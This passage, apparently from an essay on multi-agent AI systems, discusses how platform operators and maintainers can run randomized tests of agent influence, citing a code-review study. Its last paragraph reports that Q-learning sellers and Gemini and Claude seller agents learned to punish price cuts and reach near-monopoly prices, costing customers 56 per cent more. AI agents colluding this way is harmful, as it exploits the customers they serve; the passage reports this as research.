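The owner of a single agent can rarely meet all four requirements, but the operator of the platform where agents meet often can. A marketplace, for example, records every offer and sale, and it can introduce random variation without asking the sellers. To test whether the fast seller harms the slow one, it could delay the fast seller's offers by ten seconds for a random half of customers. Suppose the slow seller wins 5 of 100 customers normally and 40 of 100 when the other offer is delayed. Chance would typically shift that difference by only about 5 percentage points, so 200 customers would be enough to answer the question in an afternoon. The sellers would not have to disclose anything or stay unchanged for months.

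The maintainers of a software project have similar authority. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that 35.0 per cent of CodeRabbit's comments on code by Anthropic's Claude Code were refactoring suggestions, compared with 10.5 per cent for Copilot's code. They warned that differences in the pull requests might explain this, since people may give the two agents different work. Maintainers could rule out that explanation by assigning tasks to the two agents at random. In the concourse, the station's owner might be able to do something comparable, but the railway and the shop could not.

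Detecting an influence does not settle what the agents should do with it. A seller that takes its competitors' prices into account, as the cameras did with their neighbours' settings, can learn to cut its price whenever they cut theirs and to leave high prices alone. As Lee recounts, Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning sellers learned to punish a lower price and then return to the high one. In Lee's market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, nearly every run ended close to monopoly profits. The market would count as well integrated by the criteria of Bellman and colleagues, because each seller did its job, gained from the others and suffered no harm, but its customers paid 56 per cent more than the competitive price.
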